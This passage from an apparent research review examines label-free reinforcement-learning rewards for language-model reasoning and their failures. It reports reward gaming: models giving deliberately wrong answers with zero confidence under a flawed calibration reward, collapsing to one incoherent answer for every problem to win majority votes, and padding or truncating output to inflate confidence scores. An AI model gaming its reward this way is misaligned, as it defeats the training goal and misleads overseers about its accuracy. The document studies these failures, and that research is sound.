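Training with correct labels can also raise a model's confidence and make that confidence a worse guide to correctness, so neither change is distinctive of label-free rewards. One difference between the two kinds of reward is how they treat wrong answers. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer with probability 0.8 and the right one with probability 0.2. A reward for correctness lowers the wrong answer's logit by 0.16. A majority vote with many samples raises it by the same amount, and entropy minimization raises it by 0.22. A reward based on correct labels never reinforces the wrong answer, but it can fail to correct it, since GRPO makes no update when every sampled response is wrong and all of them score zero.

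Rewarding correct answers and rewarding confidence also differ in how later training is affected when confidence becomes less informative. When this happened to Qwen3-8B during training that rewarded correct answers, the reward was unaffected because it came from an answer key. A confidence reward would have become a worse proxy for accuracy, and the next update would still have relied on it. The image experiments are consistent with this kind of decline, but they don't establish how fast it would happen in a language model.

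### Rewards for calibration

Reinforcement learning can also make a model's confidence more accurate, if the reward is designed for it. A method called RLCR has the model state a confidence c after its answer and pays

z − (c − z)²

where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that is right 70% of the time and states 0.95 earns 0.43 on average. If it states 0.7, it earns 0.49, which is the most it can get at that accuracy. In general, honest confidence earns the square of the accuracy, so the model also gains by being right more often.

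In tests by Ma and colleagues, RLCR reduced the ECE of stated confidence to 13.9%, compared with 37.2% when only correctness was rewarded, but its accuracy was slightly lower (56.5% versus 57.4%). They attribute such losses to a conflict between the gradients for accuracy and calibration. Their own method separates the two by rewarding the reasoning only for correctness and the stated confidence only for calibration, and it reached an ECE of 12.8% with 60.8% accuracy. The conflict may not be very general, though, since RLCR was slightly more accurate on mathematics than training on correctness alone in experiments by Shuoyuan Wang and colleagues.

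A small change to the formula can do much more damage. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, doubled the penalty in RLCR's reward. With that change, a model with a 40% chance of being right gets an average reward of −0.08 if it gives its best answer and states 40% confidence. It gets zero if it gives an answer that is sure to be wrong and states 0% confidence. The deliberately wrong answer gets the higher reward whenever the model's chance of being right is below one half.

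They trained a three-billion-parameter model on questions about supplied texts, some of which had key passages removed. The table gives its accuracy by difficulty.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| RLCR's reward | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| RLCR's reward with a double penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |

The model trained with the double penalty lost a larger share of its accuracy on harder questions, as expected from the calculation. On one mathematics dataset, its accuracy fell to almost zero. Under rewards with this flaw, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Tan and colleagues also derived conditions that rule out the incentive, and most rewards that met them kept accuracy close to that of the correctness-only reward, which left the most overconfidence.

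Even a sound reward can only reinforce confidence values that the model states. Shuoyuan Wang and colleagues found that three language models stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their responses, and that they mostly stated high confidence even when their answers were wrong. Suppose a model is right half the time but states 0.95 in 98% of its responses and 0.5 in the other 2%. The policy gradient favors 0.5, but it is about 13 times weaker than if the model stated the two values equally often.

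RLCR training reduced ECE in their tests, but stated confidence stayed clustered at a few high values. When they moved from an easier mathematics benchmark to a harder one, accuracy fell by 39.1% and average stated confidence by only 9.7%. They also write that RLCR failed to improve AUROC during training, which is hard to reconcile with their final results on mathematics, where AUROC was 82.4% after RLCR and 71.9% for the original model. As a remedy, they fine-tuned the model before RLCR on examples that use the whole range of confidence values, which lowered RLCR's ECE from 14.5% to 8.6% on mathematics and from 31.2% to 18.2% on general questions.

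All of these calibration rewards depend on z, which comes from an answer key, so a system adapting to unlabeled inputs can't compute them. A developer could train a model with them before deployment, but a confidence reward applied afterward would have no term to keep the model's confidence in line with its accuracy.

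## Experiments on reasoning gains in language models

Label-free rewards, which need no answer key, raised language models' scores on reasoning tests by large margins in 2025. In the most striking case, a model trained on its own majority-vote answers went from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME, a hard American mathematics contest for high-school students. Most researchers who developed these methods think the training draws out abilities the model already had. Later control experiments suggest some of these abilities are mundane, such as putting the answer where the grading program checks for it.

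### How the methods run

| Method | What it favors | Unlabeled questions | When it runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| EM-FT | Certainty about each token | 60,000 math and coding prompts | Before use |
| EM-RL | Responses with low entropy | The same 60,000 prompts | Before use |
| Intuitor | Responses with high self-certainty | 7,500 MATH problems | Before use |
| EMPO | Agreement in meaning | 20,000 math or 18,000 general questions | Before use |
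| TTRL | Agreement with the majority answer | The test questions themselves | At test time |
| RENT | Responses with low average entropy | The test questions, except on GSM8K | At test time |
| EM-INF | Certainty about each token | The question at hand | During each response, with fixed weights |

EM-FT, from Agarwal and colleagues, samples one response per prompt and directly lowers the entropy of the next-token distribution at each position in that response. Their EM-RL samples four responses per prompt and applies a policy gradient. One-shot entropy minimization resembles EM-FT but needs only a single unlabeled prompt.

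Intuitor, the method in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, samples seven responses to each problem and reinforces those with above-average self-certainty. EMPO, from *Right Question is Already Half the Answer*, groups sampled responses by meaning and rewards each response with its group's share of the samples. This soft vote also works for free-text answers. EMPO skips questions with very high entropy, because the groups are unreliable, and those with very low entropy, because more training risks overconfidence.

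For each test question, TTRL draws 64 samples to find the majority answer and then trains on 32 of them. RENT also trains on the test questions but rewards the model for low entropy, so it doesn't need to extract an answer.

Before the model picks each token, EM-INF adjusts the logits directly, taking 5 to 15 gradient steps to lower their entropy. It stops when the entropy reaches a set threshold, because going further would amount to greedy decoding. The most likely token never changes, so EM-INF acts much like a lower sampling temperature, except that it can reorder the other tokens.

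### Scores that rival training with answers

The best evidence that models have unused ability comes from comparisons with supervised training. Agarwal and colleagues gave each method the same prompts, with or without the answers. They used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an Alibaba model pretrained on a lot of mathematics, for the math tests and a different 7-billion-parameter model for the coding tests.

| Training | Uses answers | Five math benchmarks | Two coding benchmarks |
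|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 24.9% | 22.3% |
| Fine-tuning on solutions | Yes | 25.7% | 18.3% |
| GRPO | Yes | 42.1% | 25.4% |
| RLOO, a similar policy-gradient method | Yes | 43.9% | 27.5% |
| EM-FT | No | 40.2% | 22.8% |
| Soft vote | No | 40.7% | Not applicable |
| EM-RL-sequence | No | 41.6% | 26.4% |
| EM-RL-token | No | 42.9% | 27.0% |

EM-RL-token did slightly better than GRPO on both averages and came within a point of RLOO. EM-FT nearly matched GRPO in mathematics with about a thirteenth of the computation, though it hardly helped with coding. Agarwal and colleagues used a validation set to decide when to stop the reinforcement-learning runs. If that set had answers, as seems likely, the runs weren't entirely free of labels, and a deployed system couldn't do the same.

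EM-INF produced smaller gains. It raised the math average of three instruction-tuned models by 1.5 to 2.2 points, but lowering the temperature until the entropy reached a target did better on two of the three. The paper's headline result is on SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems, where EM-INF raised a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model from 4.6% to 10.7%, past GPT-4o's 9.2%. Each problem is worth about 1.5 points, so the model solved about four more problems with EM-INF than without it, and one more than GPT-4o.

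TTRL had the largest gains. Zuo and colleagues report that it raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average over four benchmarks from 31.1% to 54.9%. On the 500 problems of MATH-500, the model trained with TTRL did almost as well as the same model trained on the true answers to those problems. TTRL also raised the AIME score of DeepSeek-R1-LLaMA-8B, which had already been trained extensively in reasoning, from 51.7% to 69.2%. The exception was GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, on which Qwen2.5-Math-7B fell from 29.1% to 27.7%.

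Methods that train beforehand, without seeing the test questions, also had large gains. EMPO raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 30.7% to 48.1% on mathematics, and the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B from 32.1% to 50.1% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. After training with Intuitor only on math problems, Qwen2.5-3B also improved from 9.3% to 15.3% on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, while GRPO with correct answers left it at 8.5%. This advantage disappeared in a 7-billion-parameter model, which reached 19.0% with Intuitor and 20.0% with GRPO. Self-certainty separated right answers from wrong ones better after Intuitor training than after GRPO, so the reward still tracked accuracy after a run of this length.

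*Right Question is Already Half the Answer* attributes EMPO's gains to the model more consistently choosing good lines of reasoning learned in pretraining, not to new skills. He and colleagues argue that TTRL does more than this. If training only reinforced the original majority answer to each problem, accuracy would rise to the share of problems on which that answer was right. With 1,024 samples per problem, that share was 50.8% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but after TTRL 68.1% of the model's individual answers were right. (He and colleagues label the benchmark AIME 2024, but the scores match those Zuo and colleagues report for AMC, an easier contest.) Training must therefore have changed the most common answer on many problems. This could reflect better reasoning, or the original model may often have failed to give a readable answer, in which case the majority vote might understate that model's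 ability.

### When most votes are wrong

TTRL's success on AIME is surprising because only 37% of the initial majority answers were right. Zuo and colleagues attribute it to "lucky hits", in which the majority answer is wrong but a response with a different wrong answer still correctly gets a reward of 0. The model's answers were so scattered that the most common one made up only 16.6% of the samples, and 92% of the rewards were correct.

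That figure can be high even when the update reinforces only wrong answers. Suppose 100 samples contain 17 copies of one wrong answer, 5 copies of the right answer and 78 assorted other wrong answers. The vote gives the correct reward to those 78, so it is 78% accurate, but the update reinforces the 17 wrong responses and makes the 5 right ones less likely. Lucky hits like those 78 limit the number of reward errors, but they don't help a model learn the right answer to a question it has voted on wrongly. To do that, the model has to learn something from other questions or benefit from a general change in how it responds.

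### How much of the gain is formatting?

A grading program usually looks for the final answer in a set place, such as a box, and gives no credit for a right answer elsewhere. In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang and colleagues counted right answers in the set place separately from those elsewhere while training Qwen2.5-3B with a confidence reward and testing it on MATH-500.

| Training steps | Right answer, right format | Right answer, wrong format | All right answers |
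|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 31 | 291 |
| 20 | 288 | 1 | 289 |
| 40 | 261 | 0 | 261 |

The paper gives the last total as 235, but its breakdown shows that this is the number of wrong answers. By step 20, the model had gained 28 points of credit while giving two fewer right answers, so the whole early improvement was in formatting. This result comes from one small model, but other results suggest the same.

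Zuo and colleagues split MATH-500 by difficulty and ran TTRL separately on each of the five levels with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Accuracy rose from 25.9% to 71.2% on the easiest level and from 22.3% to 39.2% on the hardest, which they take as a sign that the model lacked the knowledge to learn from hard problems. But the untrained model did worse on the easiest level than on the third, where it scored 36.3%. Its responses to the easiest problems were also its longest, averaging 2,339 tokens with a limit of 3,072. After TTRL, they averaged 624. If the mathematics had been the main obstacle, the untrained model should have scored higher and written less on the easiest problems. It probably often kept writing after solving the problem, or never gave an answer that the grader could read.

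Intuitor's results on Qwen2.5-1.5B are even harder to attribute to better mathematics. The model's score on GSM8K's grade-school problems rose from 0.2% to 71.1%, but before training it had responded to chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense, which training mostly fixed. On MMLU-Pro, where the researchers kept the benchmark's original prompt format, its score rose only from 29.7% to 31.0%. The contrast is very large, though the comparison isn't clean because the benchmarks also cover different subjects.

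Prabhudesai and colleagues tested the formatting explanation by training the same models with a reward for correct format alone. The table shows their results for the six models, all instruction-tuned, averaged over five benchmarks.

| Model | Before | Format reward only | RENT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 15.2% | 17.0% | 20.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.8% | 40.6% | 43.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 36.3% | 37.9% | 39.6% |
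| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 47.7% | 49.9% | 52.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.2% | 52.8% | 57.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 53.1% | 57.7% | 60.1% |

The format reward alone produced between a third and two thirds of RENT's gain, so something other than format must explain the rest. Prabhudesai and colleagues conclude that RENT teaches models to think through difficult problems. However, on GSM8K, the only benchmark whose test questions RENT did not train on, five of the six models gained 1.1 points or less with RENT, and the format reward did better for three of those five. Some of these models had little room to improve. The sixth, Mistral-7B, had plenty of room and gained 11.1 points with RENT but only 1.2 with the format reward.

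### Instruction-tuned models and the word "wait"

If formatting explains much of the gain, models that already follow instructions should gain less. *No Free Lunch* found little or no improvement in instruction-tuned models. Zhang and colleagues tested intermediate models, made by averaging the weights of a base model and its instruction-tuned version. Mixtures with up to 15% of the instruction-tuned weights improved under training, while the 20% mixture and the fully tuned model hardly improved. The models that improved had initial entropies of at least 0.489, and the others had initial entropies of 0.436 or below.

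Zhang and colleagues conclude that a model's initial entropy determines whether the training helps. But their experiment can't separate this explanation from the formatting one, because adding instruction-tuned weights lowers entropy and presumably also improves formatting. Their finding also seems to conflict with the gains that RENT and TTRL produced in instruction-tuned models. The choice of questions may explain the difference, since *No Free Lunch* trained on separate problems, while RENT and TTRL mostly trained on the test itself.

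In the same experiments, the models used words such as "but" and "wait" less often. These words often mark a point where a model reconsiders its reasoning. Over 80 steps with a self-certainty reward, their frequency fell by about a third in Qwen3-1.7B and by roughly half in Qwen2.5-3B. They tend to appear where the model is uncertain what to write next, so rewarding certainty would tend to suppress them. This is a good example of a label-free objective favoring a behavioral mode that nobody asked for, in this case less reconsideration.

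It is less clear whether losing these words harms reasoning. Zhang and colleagues think the loss first reduces needless hesitation and then makes the model settle on answers too soon. But at least half of the decline came in the first 20 steps, when scores were generally still rising, so the word count alone can't show when the harm begins. A self-certainty reward also doesn't always make models write less. In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, the same Qwen2.5-3B wrote longer solutions after training on the same set of problems, and often reasoned in plain language before giving its answer even when the prompt asked for a different layout.

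### Random rewards and rising entropy

A random reward is a stricter control than a format reward because it carries no information. Shao and others had proposed, in work on "spurious rewards", that even random rewards can improve a model's reasoning. Prabhudesai and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by randomly giving each response a reward of 0 or 1.

| Reward | Average over five benchmarks |
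|---|---|
| No training | 50.2% |
| Random | 52.8% |
| Correct format | 52.8% |
| Self-certainty (Intuitor) | 55.5% |
| Majority vote (TTRL) | 55.9% |
| Low entropy (RENT) | 57.7% |

Training with random rewards gave scores within half a point of those from the format reward on every benchmark. A third of RENT's gain over the untrained model therefore required no information about confidence, while the other two thirds depended on the reward. RENT's lead over majority voting is less certain because it comes entirely from AIME, which has only 30 problems. On the other four benchmarks, both methods average about 65.5%.

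Prabhudesai and colleagues suggest that random rewards work because the gradients from right answers add up while those from wrong answers cancel. This can't be the whole explanation, because a reward that is independent of the response has an average policy gradient of zero for right and wrong answers alike. The gain must come from something else in the procedure, perhaps the way GRPO clips large changes in probability, or from chance.

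Random rewards don't help every model. When *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* tried them on the base model Qwen2.5-3B, the model's performance degraded severely. The paper's main runs used a learning rate 30 times higher than RENT's, which would let random updates move a model much further from its starting point. Still, the comparison shows that Intuitor's gains on this model, under that training recipe, depended on what it rewarded.

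A third control reverses the objective. Agarwal and colleagues cite earlier work in which training a model only to *raise* its entropy also improved performance at first, before the model collapsed. If lowering and raising entropy can both help early on, a short-lived gain is weak evidence that greater confidence caused it. Perhaps almost any small update can correct some of a base model's flaws. Agarwal and colleagues stress that the later results differ, since their own training stabilized on large datasets instead of collapsing.

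### Qwen, Llama and contaminated benchmarks

Many of the most impressive results come from Qwen models. When Agarwal and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the same math prompts, their three entropy methods raised its average score only from 19.6% to between 19.9% and 20.5%, while RLOO with correct answers raised it to 25.6%. The researchers suggest that Llama starts out with fewer useful reasoning behaviors, which would make its confidence a poor guide. But their Qwen model was a base model and their Llama model was instruction-tuned, so the comparison can't separate the effect of model family from that of instruction tuning.

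Other experiments found larger gains with Llama. TTRL raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 48.6% to 63.7% on MATH-500, although it trained on those same problems. Intuitor, which didn't train on the test problems, raised the smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct from 43.6% to 47.6%, compared with 49.4% for GRPO. The base version of that smaller model started near zero and stayed there, probably because it couldn't use the chat format and so produced almost no readable answers for training to reinforce. So Llama models can benefit, though less reliably than Qwen models.

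Contamination is another possible reason for Qwen's advantage. If a model's pretraining data included benchmark problems with their solutions, the model may have partly memorized the answers. A confidence reward would then make it produce those answers more consistently, raising its score without improving its reasoning. Training on the true answers would have much the same effect, so contamination can't be ruled out just because a label-free method matches GRPO.

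A model with public training data allows a better test because anyone can search the data for benchmark problems. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* used one such model, OLMo-2-7B. Intuitor raised the model's score on MATH-500 from 30.2% to 37.2%, and GRPO raised it to 37.4%. The gain is much smaller than in the headline Qwen results, but it shows that label-free training can match supervised training outside the Qwen family. However, the data could still be contaminated even though public access makes this detectable, and better formatting could account for some of the seven points. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, both methods made OLMo slightly worse.

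### One problem at a time

A model's average score can rise even if training makes it more certain of every answer it already prefers, right or wrong, because more of its samples will agree with the right answers it preferred and because it formats them better. A rising score is therefore compatible with the behavioral reading of a hidden reward, on which training favors confident outputs whether or not they are right. Since an average score doesn't show what happens to individual answers, testing that reading requires tracking the wrong answers too.

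He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 randomly chosen problems from MATH-500, one at a time. Each run lasted 100 epochs, with eight samples per epoch, and the reward was the average log-probability of the tokens. They checked whether the model's greedy answer was right and how confident the model was.

On 22 of the 25 problems, the greedy answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and the model became more certain of it. Two answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. On the two problems that improved, the most confident of the eight samples was usually right even while the greedy answer was wrong, so training had a correct response to reinforce. On the one that got worse, the most confident sample alternated between right and wrong. These results closely fit the sharpening account, including its point that greedy decoding can miss a response the model rates highly.

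He and colleagues then looked for effects on other problems. They chose six problems on which the most confident sample was mostly wrong, trained the model on each one separately, and tested it on two problems not used in training. As expected, the training reinforced wrong answers on the six, but the model's answers to both test problems changed from wrong to right.

This is a remarkable result, but it is weakened by the choice of test problems, the same two whose answers had changed from wrong to right in the first experiment. The model was already close to solving them, so a general push toward confidence may have been enough, whichever problem it came from. A random set of test problems would have been more informative, especially if it included some that the model initially got right, since the same push might have made those answers wrong.

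A larger experiment avoids this weakness by testing on whole benchmarks. He et al. picked 32 training problems on which the most common of 64 sampled answers was wrong and made up more than 40% of the samples. They trained the model on its majority votes. In some early steps, one or two of the 32 votes were right. After 100 steps none were, and the vote reward kept climbing as the model settled on its wrong answers. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC problems still improved.

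Press and colleagues had found something similar in image classifiers, which got better at recognizing new images after adapting only to images they had misclassified. In both cases the benefit must come through the shared parameters, since the individual pseudo-labels were wrong. For a language model, the shared change could be as simple as finishing on time and boxing the answer, or it could be a better way of working through problems, and accuracy alone can't distinguish these. The results on the training problems are easier to interpret. The model became steadily more certain of answers that were almost all wrong, as the behavioral reading predicts, even while its scores on mathematics benchmarks rose.

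## Experiments that train language models until they fail

Several groups have kept training language models on label-free rewards well past the early gains. In most of their runs that trained on thousands of problems, accuracy eventually fell while the reward stayed high or kept rising.

### A long run on 17,000 problems

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO-17k, a collection of about 17,000 mathematics problems. They rewarded one model for agreeing with the majority of eight sampled answers and a comparison model for answering correctly, then tested both on AIME and AMC contest problems. During training they tracked reward accuracy, the share of responses to which the majority vote and an answer key would give the same reward.

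At first, the model trained on majority-vote rewards matched or beat the one trained on correct answers. Later, its reward kept rising while reward accuracy and test scores fell.

The gap between reward and accuracy starts to widen before test scores fall. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* compared training Qwen3-4B-Base on majority votes with training it on correct answers, over 20 steps. The gap between the vote reward and accuracy grew from 9 to 15 percentage points with majority voting, but stayed at 9 to 10 with correct answers. Single-answer accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 23.7 points with voting and 26.2 with correct answers. The accuracy of the majority answer among 64 samples rose by only 2.6 points with voting and 9.9 with correct answers. Most of the early gain from voting therefore came from the model giving its preferred answer more consistently rather than switching to a better one.

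He and colleagues tried to prevent the decline by tuning four settings. Splitting each set of samples into many small updates was the most harmful, because the later updates used votes taken before the earlier ones changed the model. In the extreme case, training collapsed within 20 steps. Larger votes also made it collapse sooner. With 32 samples per vote it collapsed within 180 steps, and with 16 within 220, while runs with eight or fewer lasted for a full pass through the data. Unlucky votes therefore can't be the main cause, because a larger vote identifies the model's most common answer more reliably. He and colleagues think a more reliable vote reinforces that answer faster. A weak KL penalty delayed the collapse by only about 40 steps.

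Even with the most stable settings combined, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data. The paper suggests that the limit is fundamental and not an engineering problem. The tuning results support this for the rewards tested, but they come from one small model and can't rule out a different kind of remedy.

### Five rewards and how they fail

One language model failed in different ways under different rewards. He and colleagues trained it on the same problems with five rewards, tuning the settings separately for each.

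With sequence probability as the reward, the model's answers became very short, because extra tokens almost always lower that reward. He and colleagues suggest averaging the log-probability over the tokens, which would probably correct the bias toward short answers. But that average is another of the five rewards, and training with it also failed, with answers becoming long instead.

When the reward was based on averaged log-probability or averaged token entropy, the model padded its responses with repetition, which improves both averages. Every run used the same model and problems, so one run probably drifted toward brevity and another toward repetition because of the reward formula. This is strong evidence that a confidence reward can favor behaviors that nobody chose.

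Models trained with majority voting and self-certainty declined more slowly and did not collapse within one pass through the data. Voting depends only on the final answer, so it doesn't directly reward brevity or padding. It is less clear why self-certainty was stable, since it also averages over tokens and could reward padding. He et al. think it is less aggressive because it measures distance from a uniform distribution. They also found that it improved performance less, so it may have lasted longer partly because it changed the model less.

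Other groups found self-certainty unstable. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B remained stable on mathematics with majority voting but collapsed after about 200 steps with self-certainty. Every other model tested there failed in prolonged training with these rewards. In *Two is better than one* (2026), Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters collapsed when they trained on a single self-generated reward. By the end, the grading program could read none of their answers to GSM8K problems. Combining self-certainty with a vote delayed the smaller model's collapse by about 60 steps. Both models stayed stable through all 340 training steps only with an additional KL penalty on selected tokens. The ranking of the rewards evidently depends on the model and the training recipe, but training eventually failed in most of these experiments.

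### One answer to every problem

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) found an extreme failure of majority voting. They trained two models, each on three sets of problems.

| Training problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen3-14B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| DAPO (about 17,000) | Peaked at 400–600 steps, then collapsed | Collapsed |
| MATH (12,000) | Stable at first, collapsed after more than two passes | Stable |
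| Past AIME contests (919) | Stable for ten passes | Mixed results |

On DAPO, the smaller model's test accuracy roughly doubled, reaching about three quarters of the final accuracy of a model trained on correct answers. It then fell sharply, just as the vote reward and the distance from the original model jumped. The model trained on correct answers kept improving gradually over the same period. After 1,200 steps of training on the vote reward, the smaller model answered every problem with a string of incoherent tokens followed by the number 1.

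This behavior earns the full vote reward, because all the answers to any one problem agree. But a different fixed answer for each problem would earn just as much, so the reward alone doesn't explain why the model gave the same answer to every problem. The network's parameters are shared across problems, as in Ding's model, which probably makes a single answer easier to learn.

The incoherent text fits the formula too, because the majority-vote reward depends only on the final answer. A reward for token-level confidence would have penalized those nearly random tokens. A model trained with majority voting can therefore become completely consistent in its answers while becoming much less certain about the tokens that precede them.

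Two other experiments also trace the problem to the final answer. *Co-rewarding* (2025) tested models on programming and general knowledge before and after they collapsed in mathematics training. Scores on these subjects fell after a collapse with self-certainty or entropy, but changed little after a collapse with majority voting. The proposed explanation for the small change is that the model learned to put a consistent wrong answer in the final answer box while its reasoning remained mostly intact. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) kept a model stable for ten passes through the data by masking the answer tokens during training, and the collapse returned as soon as the mask was removed. The incoherent text that Shafayat and colleagues saw suggests that the reasoning can also deteriorate if training continues long enough.

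Shafayat and colleagues also computed the majority answers once, from the original model, and used them as fixed labels. Training became much more stable and reached similar accuracy. This is good evidence that the collapse depends on feedback, in which the model generates new labels as it changes. Fixed labels may have a drawback, however. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, labels from a frozen model were nearly as accurate as fresh ones, but training on them reproduced much less of the update that correct answers would have given.

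Another remedy was to train on only the easiest third of DAPO, which prevented collapse for three passes. Shafayat and colleagues could select these problems without labels, by how often the majority answer appeared among the samples. The vote reward soon reached about 0.9, which left the model little to learn from. They note that the model might still collapse in a longer run.

### Training on a few problems

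Smaller sets of problems appear to be safer. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on random subsets of DAPO-17k for 600 steps each, with 32 problems per step, so training on the small subsets repeated each problem far more often.

| Problems | Average times the model saw each one | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 600 | Stable |
| 128 | 150 | Stable |
| 512 | 38 | Vote reward rose, accuracy fell |
| 2,048 | 9 | Vote reward rose, accuracy fell |
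| 8,192 | 2 | Vote reward rose, accuracy fell |
| 16,384 | 1 | Vote reward rose, accuracy fell |

They repeated the three smallest settings with three random seeds. The model never collapsed with 32 problems and always did with 512. Repeating problems evidently didn't cause the collapse, since the most repetitive runs were stable.

He and colleagues suggest that training on only a few problems leads to local overfitting, in which the model learns particular answers without changing its general behavior. To check this, they measured the trained model's KL divergence from the original model on the training problems. After 600 steps, the divergence was 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512. The increase fits their explanation, but a factor of two is modest for such different outcomes. The larger divergence could also be a result of the collapse rather than its cause.

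They then imitated test-time adaptation by training on the 40 problems of AMC 2023 without their answers. Accuracy rose on those problems and on AIME 2024, and both the vote reward and accuracy leveled off without collapsing. Even the 32 problems with mostly wrong majority answers didn't cause a general decline.

Shafayat and colleagues found a similar plateau when they trained a model on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. The model soon gave a consistent answer to nearly every problem, so voting gave little further training signal. Accuracy stayed high, but the final majority answers were only slightly better than the original model's. Training on a few problems can thus be stable because it soon stops changing the model, which also leaves the remaining mistakes uncorrected.

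### Losses hidden by the average

He and colleagues conclude that test-time training is a safe application of these rewards. Their evidence is that average accuracy didn't fall, but an average can hide losses on individual problems. Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, looked for such losses by tracking each problem separately during majority-vote training. Across three models and two benchmarks, 21.6% of problems were "degraded", meaning the model could solve them at first but later did worse on them. Only 0.7% were "learned". The results varied greatly between models, as the MATH-500 figures show.

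| Model | Degraded problems | Learned problems | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 53.8% | 0.2% | 43.9% | 52.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 13.8% | 0.6% | 77.2% | 81.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.8% | 0.4% | 52.9% | 89.1% |

The categories make the training look worse than it was. Qwen3-4B gained 36 points of accuracy with almost no "learned" problems, so that category must leave out problems the model went from solving sometimes to solving reliably. If Llama had completely lost the ability to solve 53.8% of the problems, its accuracy couldn't exceed 46.2%, but Lin and colleagues report 52.1%. Either many of the declines were partial, or the reported accuracy came from an earlier point in training.

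Lin and colleagues' vote records are more convincing evidence of harm. Among the MATH-500 problems that Llama ended up doing worse on or never solved, the correct answer won about 58% of the votes early in training and almost none in the final third. Problems that degraded rarely recovered. They also found a warning sign that needs no labels. The share of problems whose majority answer changes from one step to the next rises early, then drops as the model settles on its answers. This drop comes before accuracy visibly falls.

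One remedy is to reward rare answers so that the correct one doesn't disappear. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, added a bonus for rare answers when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH-500 problems. The bonus kept individual problems from collapsing onto one answer and raised the chance that at least one of 32 samples was right, but it lowered the accuracy of single answers compared with voting alone. Concentrating on one answer improves single-answer accuracy but also eliminates the alternatives. Hwang and Hwang prove, for a single problem, that a form of exploration that treats all answers alike can keep a correct answer available but can't make it overtake a wrong majority.

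### From a fixed set to a stream

A deployed system might receive new problems indefinitely, while the stable runs reused the same few problems. The largest of the six subsets is the most like an endless stream because the model saw most of its problems about once, and accuracy on that run fell within 600 steps. A developer could limit this risk by restoring the original weights after every small group of problems, as RDumb does at intervals for image classifiers, but He and colleagues didn't test this.

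*Continual Test-Time Learning with Evolution Strategies* (Hao, Duan and colleagues, 2026) reports the longest stream of tasks so far. Qwen3-0.6B was adapted without labels to mathematics, then general knowledge, then medicine, over 3,000 steps in total. Existing methods, including TTRL, lost much of what they had gained on earlier tasks. The paper's own method takes the vote among slightly altered copies of the model and penalizes distance from the original. It lost its mathematics gains more slowly and had the best final scores in all three subjects. Some of the losses may be ordinary forgetting, which can also occur when a model trains on correct answers for one task after another.

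Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed stable on 919 AIME problems for ten passes, which is about 570 steps at the batch size Shafayat and colleagues normally used, so 128 problems is not a general safety limit either. Stability presumably depends on both the number of problems and how often the model's confident answers are right. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* predicts trouble when a model has the same misconception about many problems, which could happen in a small set drawn from one narrow subject.

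Larger models can fail sooner than smaller ones. He and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B-Base became unstable sooner than Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and that an eight-billion-parameter Llama-based model collapsed about 40 steps before its three-billion-parameter counterpart. They think greater capacity makes a model more sensitive to errors in the reward. Shafayat and colleagues' experiment with a 14-billion-parameter model shows that collapse can happen at that size too, but these results are weak evidence about much larger models.

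Accuracy is also a narrow measure of safety. A model could keep its score on 40 contest problems while becoming more repetitive or expressing doubt less often in ordinary use. The dataset-size and AMC experiments were not designed to detect such changes.

### Model collapse step

Since the time to failure depends heavily on the model, He and colleagues propose using it as a diagnostic. They define the model collapse step as the training step at which reward accuracy falls below 1% under majority voting. By then the model gives the same wrong answer almost every time, so nearly every response is wrongly rewarded. A model whose confidence is a better guide to correctness should take longer to reach this point.

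Among seven models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families, those that took longer to collapse generally improved more on AIME 2024 when trained on correct answers. The collapse step predicted this improvement better than a common measure, how much more often a model finds a right answer in 256 attempts than in one. With settings chosen to speed up failure, the seven models collapsed after 14 to 195 steps. These tests used about 1.2 billion tokens in total, compared with 6.7 billion for training all seven models on correct answers.

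The diagnostic is promising for choosing a model to train, but the evidence comes from only seven models and a 30-problem benchmark. He and colleagues also write that the diagnostic needs no correct answers, but their definition uses reward accuracy, which compares the vote with an answer key. A system without labels would need a substitute, such as a sudden jump in the vote reward or the drop in changing majorities that Lin and colleagues observed.

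### Checking the answer

Using the puzzle Countdown, He and colleagues contrasted agreement and confidence with a reward that depends on checking the solution. In Countdown, the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 3, 5 and 7 can make 26 as 3 × 7 + 5. Finding an expression can be hard, but checking one takes only simple arithmetic.

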